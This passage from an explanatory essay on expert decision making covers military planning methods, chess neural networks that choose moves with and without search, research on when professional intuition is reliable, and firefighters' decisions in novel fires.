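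These checks test an existing plan for faults, so they may not reveal a better plan of a different kind. Requiring three plans could reveal one, but only if the staff takes all three seriously, because two plans that nobody intends to use don't protect against bias. Thunholm's quick sketches seem a sensible compromise, since they take little time and the planners make them before spending hours on one idea.

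Hammel also expected the Army to face unknown enemies using unfamiliar tactics, which would make past experience a poor guide. The RPM's developers concede that commanders will make worse plans in unfamiliar situations, but say that staffs using the MDMP will too. They see no reason comparing three plans should help more in a new situation than in a familiar one. If the staff misunderstands the enemy, all three plans may share the same mistake. But the plans may instead rest on different assumptions, and comparing them could show the staff that it doesn't know which assumption is true. The published results don't compare the two methods against familiar and unfamiliar enemies, so neither side has direct evidence.

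### What the armies adopted

Hammel recommended that the US Army keep teaching the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP) to junior leaders and add the Recognition Planning Model (RPM) to its doctrine for experienced commanders in familiar situations. The Army's draft planning manual at the time still had the MDMP's seven steps. When time was short, it already let commanders limit the number of courses of action or direct the staff to develop only one, although it said that the staff should master the full procedure first. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether developing a single plan should be the normal method or a shortcut, and less about whether it was ever acceptable.

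By 2006, PUT was the only tactical planning method the Swedish National Defence College taught to army and navy officers. Jensen reports that PUT had replaced the army's older guidelines for battalions and that the army was considering it for brigades. In 2021 the Swedish Defence University said that all three services used it "at the platoon level". "Platoon" may be a loose translation of the Swedish word for a military unit, since Thunholm designed PUT mainly for brigades and divisions.

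PUT hasn't replaced the more elaborate methods at every level. In *Rethinking Military Planning for Modern Warfare*, Wallin (2024) lists Sweden's planning and command method (SPL) and two NATO procedures as current models, and says that Swedish forces use PUT mostly at lower tactical levels. Wallin, a lieutenant colonel on the Swedish army staff, wants higher levels to use it too because he thinks the longer methods are too slow for war against an equal opponent. He still sees a use for them in sustained operations and when land, sea and air forces have to work together.

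### From a good plan to success in war

Planning exercises can measure how long a staff takes and whether experts like the result, but they usually can't show which plan would have won. Thunholm wrote that there was no agreement on what makes a military decision good, and that no plan is objectively right because its success depends on timing and the enemy's actions. One expert may prefer a complete plan and another a bold one. Three of Thunholm's six criteria were speed, a clear goal, and whether the plan feels credible and necessary to those who must carry it out. PUT was designed to improve all three, so including them in a score would give PUT an advantage even if its plans were no more likely to defeat an enemy.

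The value of speed also depends on when the enemy will attack. Saving two hours out of ten may let the units rehearse or move before the attack. If the attack is three days away, the staff could have used those hours to look for a better plan. Schmitt and Klein believe that a good idea carried out well beats a better idea carried out badly, but an exercise that ends when the staff issues its orders can't test this.

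Researchers could run a more realistic test by having staffs use each method against a live opponent, fighting out the plans in a simulation, and repeating the trial with both familiar and unfamiliar enemies. The results would still depend on the simulation's assumptions about what wins battles, and Thunholm thought military theorists had only speculative ideas about why one battalion defeats another.

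## Chess networks that choose moves without a search procedure

Cutting a chess master's thinking time doesn't stop him from looking ahead in the time he has left, but researchers can switch off the search procedure in some chess programs. AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero (Leela) each combine a neural network, which rates moves and evaluates positions, with a separate search procedure that uses the network's output to explore lines of play. With the search switched off, the program plays whatever move the network rates highest. If it still plays well, some form of recognition may be enough for good chess, at least in a machine.

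A neural network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's answers match a large set of examples. The trained network processes each position in a fixed number of stages, called layers, before giving an answer, so it does the same amount of work on an obvious recapture as on a difficult sacrifice.

### Learning from an engine that searches

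Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, carried out the best-known test at Google DeepMind.

1. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess site.
2. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimate the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.
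3. They trained a network to predict these estimates. Given a position and a move, it divides the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 ranges and gives a probability for each.
4. To play, they ran the network once for every legal move and chose the move with the highest expected value, Q = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₁₂₈z₁₂₈, where z is the chance of winning that a range stands for and p is its probability.

The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Memorised positions can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data.

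Scoring every legal move is already part of a search. The network gets a complete list of candidate moves and evaluates each one, but it doesn't set up the resulting position or evaluate the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly from the position, which is closer to pure recognition. In a comparison of small networks trained on the same games, this version was 492 Elo points weaker than the one that scores every move.

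About half of that gap came from the amount of training data. Training on Stockfish's estimates gives the network roughly 30 examples per position, one for each legal move, while training on the best move gives only one. When both versions had the same number of examples, the difference fell to 252 points. Human players don't get an evaluation of every move they could have played, so these networks learn from much richer feedback than a chess master does.

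### The dispute over the 2895 rating

The large network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level, but it played only 174 of these games. In a separate run, mostly against other programs, it was rated 2299. They suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions that programs play on, the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable, and the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs.

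In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because they think it "outruns the evidence". Online ratings are well above those from over-the-board tournaments, and nobody has tested such a network at classical time controls. This matters because a human opponent plays better with two hours on the clock, while the network does the same fixed calculation however much time it has.

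Outside Lichess blitz, Miłosz and colleagues found only one record of games against a person, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Five games against someone that far below grandmaster level provide little evidence about grandmaster strength.

The 2895 rating includes limited help from Stockfish. When several moves all win, the network gives them nearly the same score, so it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them. In one game, a smaller version passed up a mate in three for a mate in five. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both programs gave all five a winning chance above 99%. This helped the network finish games it was already winning, but did not help it reach winning positions.

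*CHSM8* (2026) rated the same networks by their results against Stockfish. It put the 270-million-parameter network at 2505, below a version half its size at 2584, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had found the larger one 40 points stronger. The networks are clearly strong, but their exact rating depends on who they play and how the researchers run the games.

### How much search adds

Comparing a program with and without its search procedure avoids the problem of different player pools. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. The versions with search ran 400 simulations per move. In each simulation, the program extends a promising line and evaluates the position it reaches.

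| | Network's top move, one pass | Network evaluates the position after each legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 566 points to Leela's top move and 693 to AlphaZero's. By the Elo formula, Leela without search would score about 4% against Leela with it. The middle column amounts to looking one ply ahead in every direction, and that alone gains 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. (Part of this gain may arise because the network uses different outputs to suggest moves and to judge positions.)

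On the same scale, the DeepMind network is rated 2299, and the engine it was trained to imitate, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, is rated 2711. The network would therefore score about 8.5% of the points in games against that engine.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues have since built a stronger network by adapting its design to the geometry of the chessboard (*Chessformer*, 2026). They trained it on games that Leela played against itself while searching about 600 positions per move. The network scores all moves in one pass, so it is a cleaner test of recognition than the DeepMind network. They rated it 2374 on a scale that again put the DeepMind network at 2299, and it used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. The lead is modest, given margins of error of about 37 points on each rating. When the new network evaluated the position after every legal move, its rating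 rose to 2466.

Monroe and colleagues also put this network into the full Leela engine, which gained more than 100 rating points over a version with an older network and beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Better recognition therefore improves search as well as partly replacing it. The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, but these come from a computer rating list and aren't comparable with the figures above.

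Good recognition can still outperform a shallow search. *CHSM8* tested a network called ChessLFM, which gains about 310 points from a three-step search but then takes 30 times as long per move. Two of the networks introduced in the paper, using a single pass, were still 50 to 70 points better in direct play than ChessLFM with search.

### Future moves inside the network

A network without a separate search procedure might still look ahead within its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a 15-layer Leela network does this. For each of the 64 squares, the network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Parts of the network called attention heads carry information between squares.

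Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't get there until the third ply.

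Their first method, activation patching, tests whether it does. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then ran the strong network on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this makes the right move much less likely, the network's choice depends on the information stored on that square. Replacing the activations on the third-ply square in one of the later layers lowered the log-odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first-ply square and the altered square, the largest drop from patching any of the other 61 squares was 0.55.

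One attention head often carries information from the third-ply square back to the square of the first move. Cutting this link lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate program that uses the network's activations to predict the best move two plies after the first. It was right 92% of the time. This shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so the patching and the cut link are stronger evidence.

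The three methods show that the network represents future moves and relies on them in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim this happens in every position. They also found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, although a search would have to consider that reply. In 83% of their puzzles, the reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, so it may have been too obvious to need much calculation.

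Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh plies. His probe's accuracy for the seventh ply was low, but higher than on a network with random parameters. The fifth-ply square mattered a lot in some types of puzzle and hardly at all in others, depending partly on which moves landed on the same square.

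Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. This is the best evidence that the network considers alternatives, which is part of search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger Leela network works on different candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a person using progressive deepening follows one line at a time.

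The network may nevertheless have learned the whole combination as a pattern. A player who knows the sacrifice on g6 followed by mate on the h-file can see both moves without working out the second from the first. He too would associate h4 with the mate, and disrupting that association would spoil his choice. Activation patching can show that the network uses information about a future move, but not whether the network calculated that move or recognised it.

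### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, which a one-ply search would have found. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that the network can make such mistakes after it has already reached the right answer. The study used the logit lens, which sends an intermediate layer's activations directly to the network's output stage to show what move the network would play if it stopped there. The moves were rated 1117 points after twelve of the fifteen layers and 2268 after all fifteen, so the last three layers add more strength than the first twelve.

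The network's later layers also make some answers worse. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. The right move began a sacrifice in 87% of them, and nearly half ended in checkmate. In about two thirds, the network played a quiet move instead.

To check whether the intermediate layers had solved the forgotten puzzles by luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests on those puzzles and got similar results. For instance, the probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network still represented the winning line, and its output partly depended on that line, but something else influenced the output more.

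The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because its late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They tested this by steering, or adding a fixed adjustment to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

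This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the preference explains them all. Most puzzles have aggressive solutions, so a push towards aggression should help with puzzles in general. With that push, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A network that is better at puzzles may even be worse at playing full games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, it improved at them but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

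Training rewards Leela's network for matching the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it devoted 93.1% of its simulations to the right move, so the override doesn't come from a fault in the training target. Such positions are probably so rare in the training games that the network learned a usually sensible rule and applied it where it fails.

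A short check would correct many of these mistakes. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. The full engine also recovered the solutions once it had enough time to search. This supports the view that recognition works best with a little simulation, because the same network that suggested the wrong move could identify the right one as better by evaluating the resulting positions.

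The network's layers don't correspond closely to steps of look-ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network from the Chessformer project that predicts the moves a human player of a given rating would make. He raised the rating it was set to imitate from 700 to 2500 without changing its parameters, and switched off each attention head in turn to measure its effect. For forks, the average layer of the heads, weighted by their effect, moved between 0.5 and 0.9 of a layer deeper as the rating rose, in a network of eight layers.

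Litman compares this with the finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But the average also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders. Mates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts. If the network used an extra layer for each extra ply, mates in three should have shifted the most.

### Predicting human moves with and without search

Maia-3 can also help test how much human play resembles recognition. In a single pass, without search, it correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves people make in online blitz. Monroe and colleagues compare it with an earlier network, Allie, which predicted 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. Search therefore barely improved predictions of ordinary players' moves, although Allie's search may have been unlike the players' own.

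Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found a much larger effect among elite players. His program uses Stockfish's evaluations to adjust the probabilities of Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves. This reduced the prediction error by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess, by 4.3% for those between 2800 and 2900, and by 21.9% for those above 3000. Carlson concludes that calculation sets the best players apart.

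A simpler explanation for the jump at 2800 is that, for blitz games, which make up most of his data, Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations only for players rated 2800 or more. Below that level, the program had no engine search to benefit from. His comparison of versions trained with and without the evaluations shows that they help above 2800. But the best players also recognise more good moves, so their choices would agree with Stockfish more often even if they calculated nothing. Carlson's best evidence that they do calculate is that the gain was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. Even so, a strong player may recognise such a flaw without calculating.

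### Search trees in language models' written reasoning

Language models that reason in writing before they answer offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers can read the lines of play the models consider. Chen and colleagues had 27 models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, another language model converted the text of each turn into a search tree. The researchers checked a sample of these trees against trees prepared by hand.

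The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 plies, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of four to six plies for people, but they inferred it from the moves people chose, so comparing it with a count of written moves may exaggerate the difference.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues separated the effects of breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth, breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth didn't (p = 0.82). There were few models, and broader trees also tended to be deeper, so this is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter at all.

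Their analysis of individual moves is more convincing. They compared two ways a model might use its tree. It could work backwards from the ends of the lines, as minimax does, or look only at the position immediately after each first move. The second method predicted the moves better for every model. When the two methods disagreed and one was right, the second was right on 1,236 turns and the first on 512. Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the written reasoning and found that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts.

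Deep lines might also predict moves badly because they contain poor replies, in which case the model should ignore them. These models date from around 2025, and newer ones may plan differently. Still, the study shows that a written search need not determine the move. Leela's network, by contrast, produces no written search but does use moves several plies ahead.

### Two readings of the results

One interpretation is that recognition has replaced search in these networks. A single pass through a network chooses moves well enough to beat nearly all human players in fast games, and its mistakes, such as missing a mate in one, are ones that even a minimal search would avoid.

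On the other reading, these networks still rely on search, some of which took place during training. Stockfish searched billions of positions to label the DeepMind network's examples, and Leela ran a search for every move in the games its networks learned from. The rest of the search may take place in the networks' layers, where studies by Jenner and colleagues and by Cruz found representations of future moves.

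Search during training doesn't count as search by the definition used here, but it shows that acquiring these patterns took a lot of computation. Networks that imitate people instead of engines also play well. *CHSM8* rates Maia-3, a newer version of Allie and the three DeepMind networks between about 2230 and 2580. The weakest DeepMind network is at 2403, so one of the two networks that imitate people must be near 2230. But people had calculated many of the moves that network learned from. Miłosz and colleagues slightly improved a network through games against itself without search, but that network had already learned from Leela's search. None of these networks became strong without learning from look-ahead by people or engines.

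Look-ahead within the layers would count as search, because it happens while the network is choosing a move. The search would have to be limited, since a network with 15 layers can't compute for longer when a position is hard. Adding layers doesn't easily remove this limit. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles, compared with 79.5% for both 8 and 32. More accurate labels didn't clearly help either, as puzzle accuracy stayed about the same when Stockfish had ten times as long to label each move.

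Unfamiliar positions could help separate the two readings. If the layers work out the consequences of moves, the network should still play fairly well when the patterns are new. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the DeepMind network drops towards amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The pieces move as usual, so a search procedure would still generate the right lines. The drop suggests that the network depends heavily on familiar arrangements, but its look-ahead might still work and lead it to positions that it can't judge. Researchers would have to repeat the patching and probing on Chess960 positions to find out whether the network still represents future moves.

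## Comparisons across occupations: where experience makes intuition reliable

Chess players and chess networks can learn from experience because the rules never change, so a pattern that worked once will usually work again. Many professionals face less regular situations, and even after decades of practice some are no more accurate than beginners.

Kahneman and Klein tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist best known for his research on errors of judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as sure of them. Klein had started by studying fire commanders whose first ideas seemed to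 work.

They came to agree on most questions. Both accepted Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, and they drew from it two conditions for reliable intuition. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably related to what will happen or what will work. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

### Valid cues and useful feedback

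Kahneman and Klein's main medical example is a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Crandall and a colleague asked them about particular cases and worked out which cues the nurses were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second study, with nurses from another hospital, confirmed the findings and turned them into a training programme.

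The nurses can't have got these cues from textbooks, so they probably learned them on the ward. Their accuracy is less clear, because Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses suspected an infection in a healthy baby. A nurse who suspected an infection in every baby would catch all the real cases.

A stock trader gets plenty of practice and fast feedback but has no valid cues. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Valid cues don't have to be certain, though. A good poker player often loses a hand he was right to bet on, but he wins more over time, so he can still learn which bets are good.

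People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

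In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) note that a shop manager who sells out never learns how many more customers would have bought. Suppose he always stocks 100 units and demand alternates between 80 and 140. His sales alternate between 80 and 100, averaging 90, while demand averages 110. Larrick and Feiler report that people who get this kind of feedback underestimate demand even when they are trained in supply management and rewarded for accuracy.

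### Where experts do well and badly

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of experts. Researchers who found biased judgements had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found impressive skill had mostly studied experts in fields like physics, where the material stays the same while the expert examines it. The table gives his classification of occupations, as Kahneman and Klein report it.

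| Evidence of skill | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
|---|---|
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Some of each | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

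Shanteau found that the successful occupations tended to have more predictable outcomes, more practice and better feedback, which fits the two conditions. But he looked for these features after sorting the occupations, so the table can't be used to test those conditions.

Paul Meehl provided much of the evidence against clinical judgement in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

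Later reviews found a smaller but still consistent advantage for formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinician did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. So clinicians often do as well as a formula but rarely do better, even though they can talk to the patient.

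Lewis Goldberg's 1970 experiment helps explain why. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated that person's judgements, then tested both the formula and the clinician on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from always giving the same answer for the same evidence.

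Psychologists express this in an equation known as the lens model. In a simplified form,

accuracy ≈ G × R_s × R_e,

where accuracy is the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the best prediction that a formula can make from the available cues. R_s measures how consistently the person applies his own way of weighing the cues, and G measures how closely that weighing matches the best one. (The full equation has another term for knowledge that the formulas miss.) If G is 0.9, R_s is 0.8 and R_e is 0.8, accuracy is about 0.58. Replacing the person with a formula that imitates him raises R_s to 1 and accuracy to 0.72. If R_e is only 0.3, the same person scores 0.22, and even a perfect judge using those cues couldn't get above 0.3.

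Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas do better than people when cues are weak, because people have trouble detecting weak cues and using them consistently. Formulas also do better at highly predictable tasks, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention. These explanations make clinicians' poor record look less like stupidity, but on some tasks clinicians apparently failed to use informative cues. Formulas outperformed them by a wide margin at diagnosing throat infections and digestive disorders, among other tasks, which is possible only if the cues contain useful information.

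### What the two still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein described their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts exposed, and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed. They also had different hunches about how often professionals have intuitions without the skill to back them up. When an organisation struggled to introduce a formula, Kahneman usually saw an obstacle to overcome, whereas Klein saw a reason to doubt the formula's value. Klein's side pointed out that a useful formula needs a known list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. A fire commander rarely has all of these when making a decision.

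Klein and Kahneman also came from traditions that measure experts differently. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same field, often relying on the opinion of peers. Kahneman's colleagues compare the professional's judgments with the best possible use of the information. An experienced clinician can easily measure up to the best in the field and still fall short of what the information allows.

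The agreement didn't end the argument. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, complained that researchers who study bias still work mostly with inexperienced participants, try to debunk experts instead of understanding them, and care more about preventing errors than about gaining insight. The first complaint doesn't apply to the studies of clinical prediction, which tested working professionals.

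### Confidence and uneven skill

A wrong intuition feels much like a right one, because people can't tell where an idea came from. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, and up to 90% at less selective ones. Checking the answer takes a few seconds, but people have little reason to check an answer that feels right.

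Confidence also depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Three reports that agree will make an analyst more confident, even if all three repeat the same rumour. Larrick and Feiler say that when people are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception: when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right, so practice can train confidence as well as judgement. But an outsider can trust a forecaster's confidence only if he knows that the forecaster gets this feedback.

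Satisficing can fail in a field without good feedback if a person relies on his confidence to judge whether an option is good enough, because his confidence may be worthless as a check.

Even in a field with good feedback, an expert may be skilled at only part of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

| Occupation | Task where skill is likely | Task where it is doubtful |
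|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Checking accounts receivable | Spotting signs of fraud |
| Weather forecasters | Forecasting temperature and rain | Forecasting hail |
| Financial analysts | Judging whether a firm will succeed | Judging whether its shares are underpriced |

The financial analyst is probably the most at risk of overconfidence. She knows a lot about the firm, and her record in judging its business may be excellent. But she gets no warning that this skill doesn't extend to predicting the share price, which requires knowing something that other investors don't.

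### Whether anyone can check the conditions in advance

If researchers decide that an environment has valid cues because its experts succeed, the theory explains nothing. Kahneman and Klein come close to this circular reasoning in discussing Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting. Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Because the specialists failed so consistently, Kahneman and Klein inferred that the problem lay in the environment, and called the task "simply impossible".

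Later forecasting tournaments, run by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others for an American intelligence agency, show why that inference is risky. Thousands of people estimated the chances of events such as the UN recognising a Palestinian state by a given date. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into teams. The accuracy of these "superforecasters" improved the next year, whereas it should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that they also beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions.

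The tournament questions had deadlines, so the results don't refute Kahneman and Klein's claim about long-term forecasts. But they show that one group's failure doesn't prove a field has no valid cues. The superforecasters also don't seem to be examples of expert intuition, because they weren't specialists in the subjects they forecast and they succeeded partly by revising their estimates often, sharing information and reviewing their mistakes.

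R_e avoids this circularity because researchers can calculate it from cues and outcomes without looking at any expert's judgements. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed temperature and precipitation forecasts in this way. Task predictability was an excellent guide to the forecasters' accuracy, and the tasks differed much more than the forecasters did. This is the best direct support for the valid-cues condition, though it comes from a single profession with unusually good records.

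R_e covers only the cues that researchers think to include. A formula based on the medical literature before the neonatal study would have left out some of the nurses' cues and made infections look less predictable than they were. A high R_e on new cases is therefore good evidence that a task can be learned, but a low one may just mean that the researchers missed some cues. For share prices, there is a separate argument that predictive cues can't exist.

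Feedback is easier to assess in advance. A researcher can record how many cases a person sees, how soon he learns the outcome, and which outcomes he never learns. A hiring manager, for example, finds out how the people he hires perform but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Fire commanders likewise don't find out how the options they reject would have worked. Kahneman and Klein's view that firefighting has fairly valid cues is plausible, but they argue for it from examples and don't measure how valid the cues are.

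In some fields, nobody can score the outcomes. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, name this as one reason professions differ in skill, along with poor feedback and a lack of good tools. Researchers can still test whether an expert gives similar answers to similar cases. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, without being told that five of them appeared twice. In 38% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than ten percentage points. Inconsistency like this limits how accurate a doctor can be, but consistency doesn't prove accuracy, since an astrologer can also reason consistently, as Larrick and Feiler note.

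Kahneman and Klein also claim that with valid cues and good feedback, skill "will eventually develop in individuals of sufficient talent". This is almost impossible to refute, because anyone who fails may have needed more time or more talent. Their own example of baseball scouts is hard to reconcile with this claim. The scouts had ample opportunity to learn, and useful statistics existed, but they often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Perhaps scouts wait too long to find out how a young player turns out, but without a stated limit on how slow feedback can be, every failure could be explained this way. The two conditions are therefore more useful for deciding when to distrust an intuition than for guaranteeing that one is sound.

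### Different tasks and different measures of success

The same result may count as success in one occupation and failure in another. Stewart and colleagues' weather forecasters did about as well as a statistical formula, and reviewers treat them as a model of expertise. When a psychologist does as well as a formula, critics ask why anyone needs the psychologist. The judgment also depends on whom the experts are compared with. Scouts in American professional football are experts compared with the public, but differences in success among them look like luck. According to Larrick and Feiler, scouts can predict which college players will do well, but no team's scouts are reliably better than another's.

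Occupations also differ in who enters them, how long people train and what happens when they make mistakes. The experts Klein studied seem less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because their errors can injure them. A comparison between firefighters and stockbrokers can't separate the effect of this danger from the effect of better cues.

Comparing different tasks within one job avoids much of this, because the people and their training stay the same. If the same forecasters do well on rain and badly on hail, differences in talent can't be the reason. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) argues for analysing expertise task by task in any case. Experiments that change only the feedback, as in the shop manager's problem, are better still, though they usually last hours rather than the years of a career.

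Poor intuition in an occupation also doesn't show that its members need to search more. If the cues are only weakly related to what happens next, looking ahead will produce poor predictions too. In the studies of clinical judgement, a fixed formula outperformed the experts without comparing alternative actions or looking ahead.

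## Recognition in unprecedented situations

Even an expert with years of practice and good feedback will sometimes meet a situation that his practice didn't cover. If expert decisions depend on recognition, they should fail in these situations, and general search should be most useful. But old knowledge helps much more with some kinds of new situation than with others.

Sometimes the parts are familiar and only their arrangement is new. One commander in the 1988 fire study had to fight a chemical fire next to storage tanks that might explode. The usual treatment for burning chemicals is foam, and the best way to cool a tank is water, but water dilutes foam and makes it useless. Klein and colleagues report that he cooled the tanks first, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were safe, then shut off the water and applied foam. He already knew both methods and how they interfere with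 each other, so all he had to work out was the order. (He didn't foresee that the runoff would seep into a neighbouring basement and create a new fire hazard.)

In other cases the goal is familiar but the usual means are missing, as when the commander at the overpass couldn't use a harness and thought of a ladder belt instead. Situations are hardest when the decision maker doesn't understand how they work. He may have plenty of ideas, but he can't predict their effects.

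### A week at the pumping station

The incident that comes closest to a situation whose workings are unknown is a fire at an oil pumping station, which Klein and colleagues kept apart from their other incidents. At Christmas 1983 an oil tank ruptured and sent a wave of burning crude across a highway to a full tank on the other side. The wind chill was about 40 degrees below zero and the site had no hydrants. Six small-town fire companies had to organise themselves on the spot, and none of their officers had seen anything like this fire before.

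They handled some parts of the fire quickly. One captain saw oil creeping along a ditch towards a chemical plant and had his men dam the ditch with salt and gravel from a truck that a volunteer happened to have. He also had the police move people out of nearby houses.

The full tank was much harder to deal with. It held 96,000 barrels, and oil was burning around the rim of its floating roof. The officers feared that it would rupture like the other one and set fire to the rest of the site. They and the people they called in tried several times to put out the fire.

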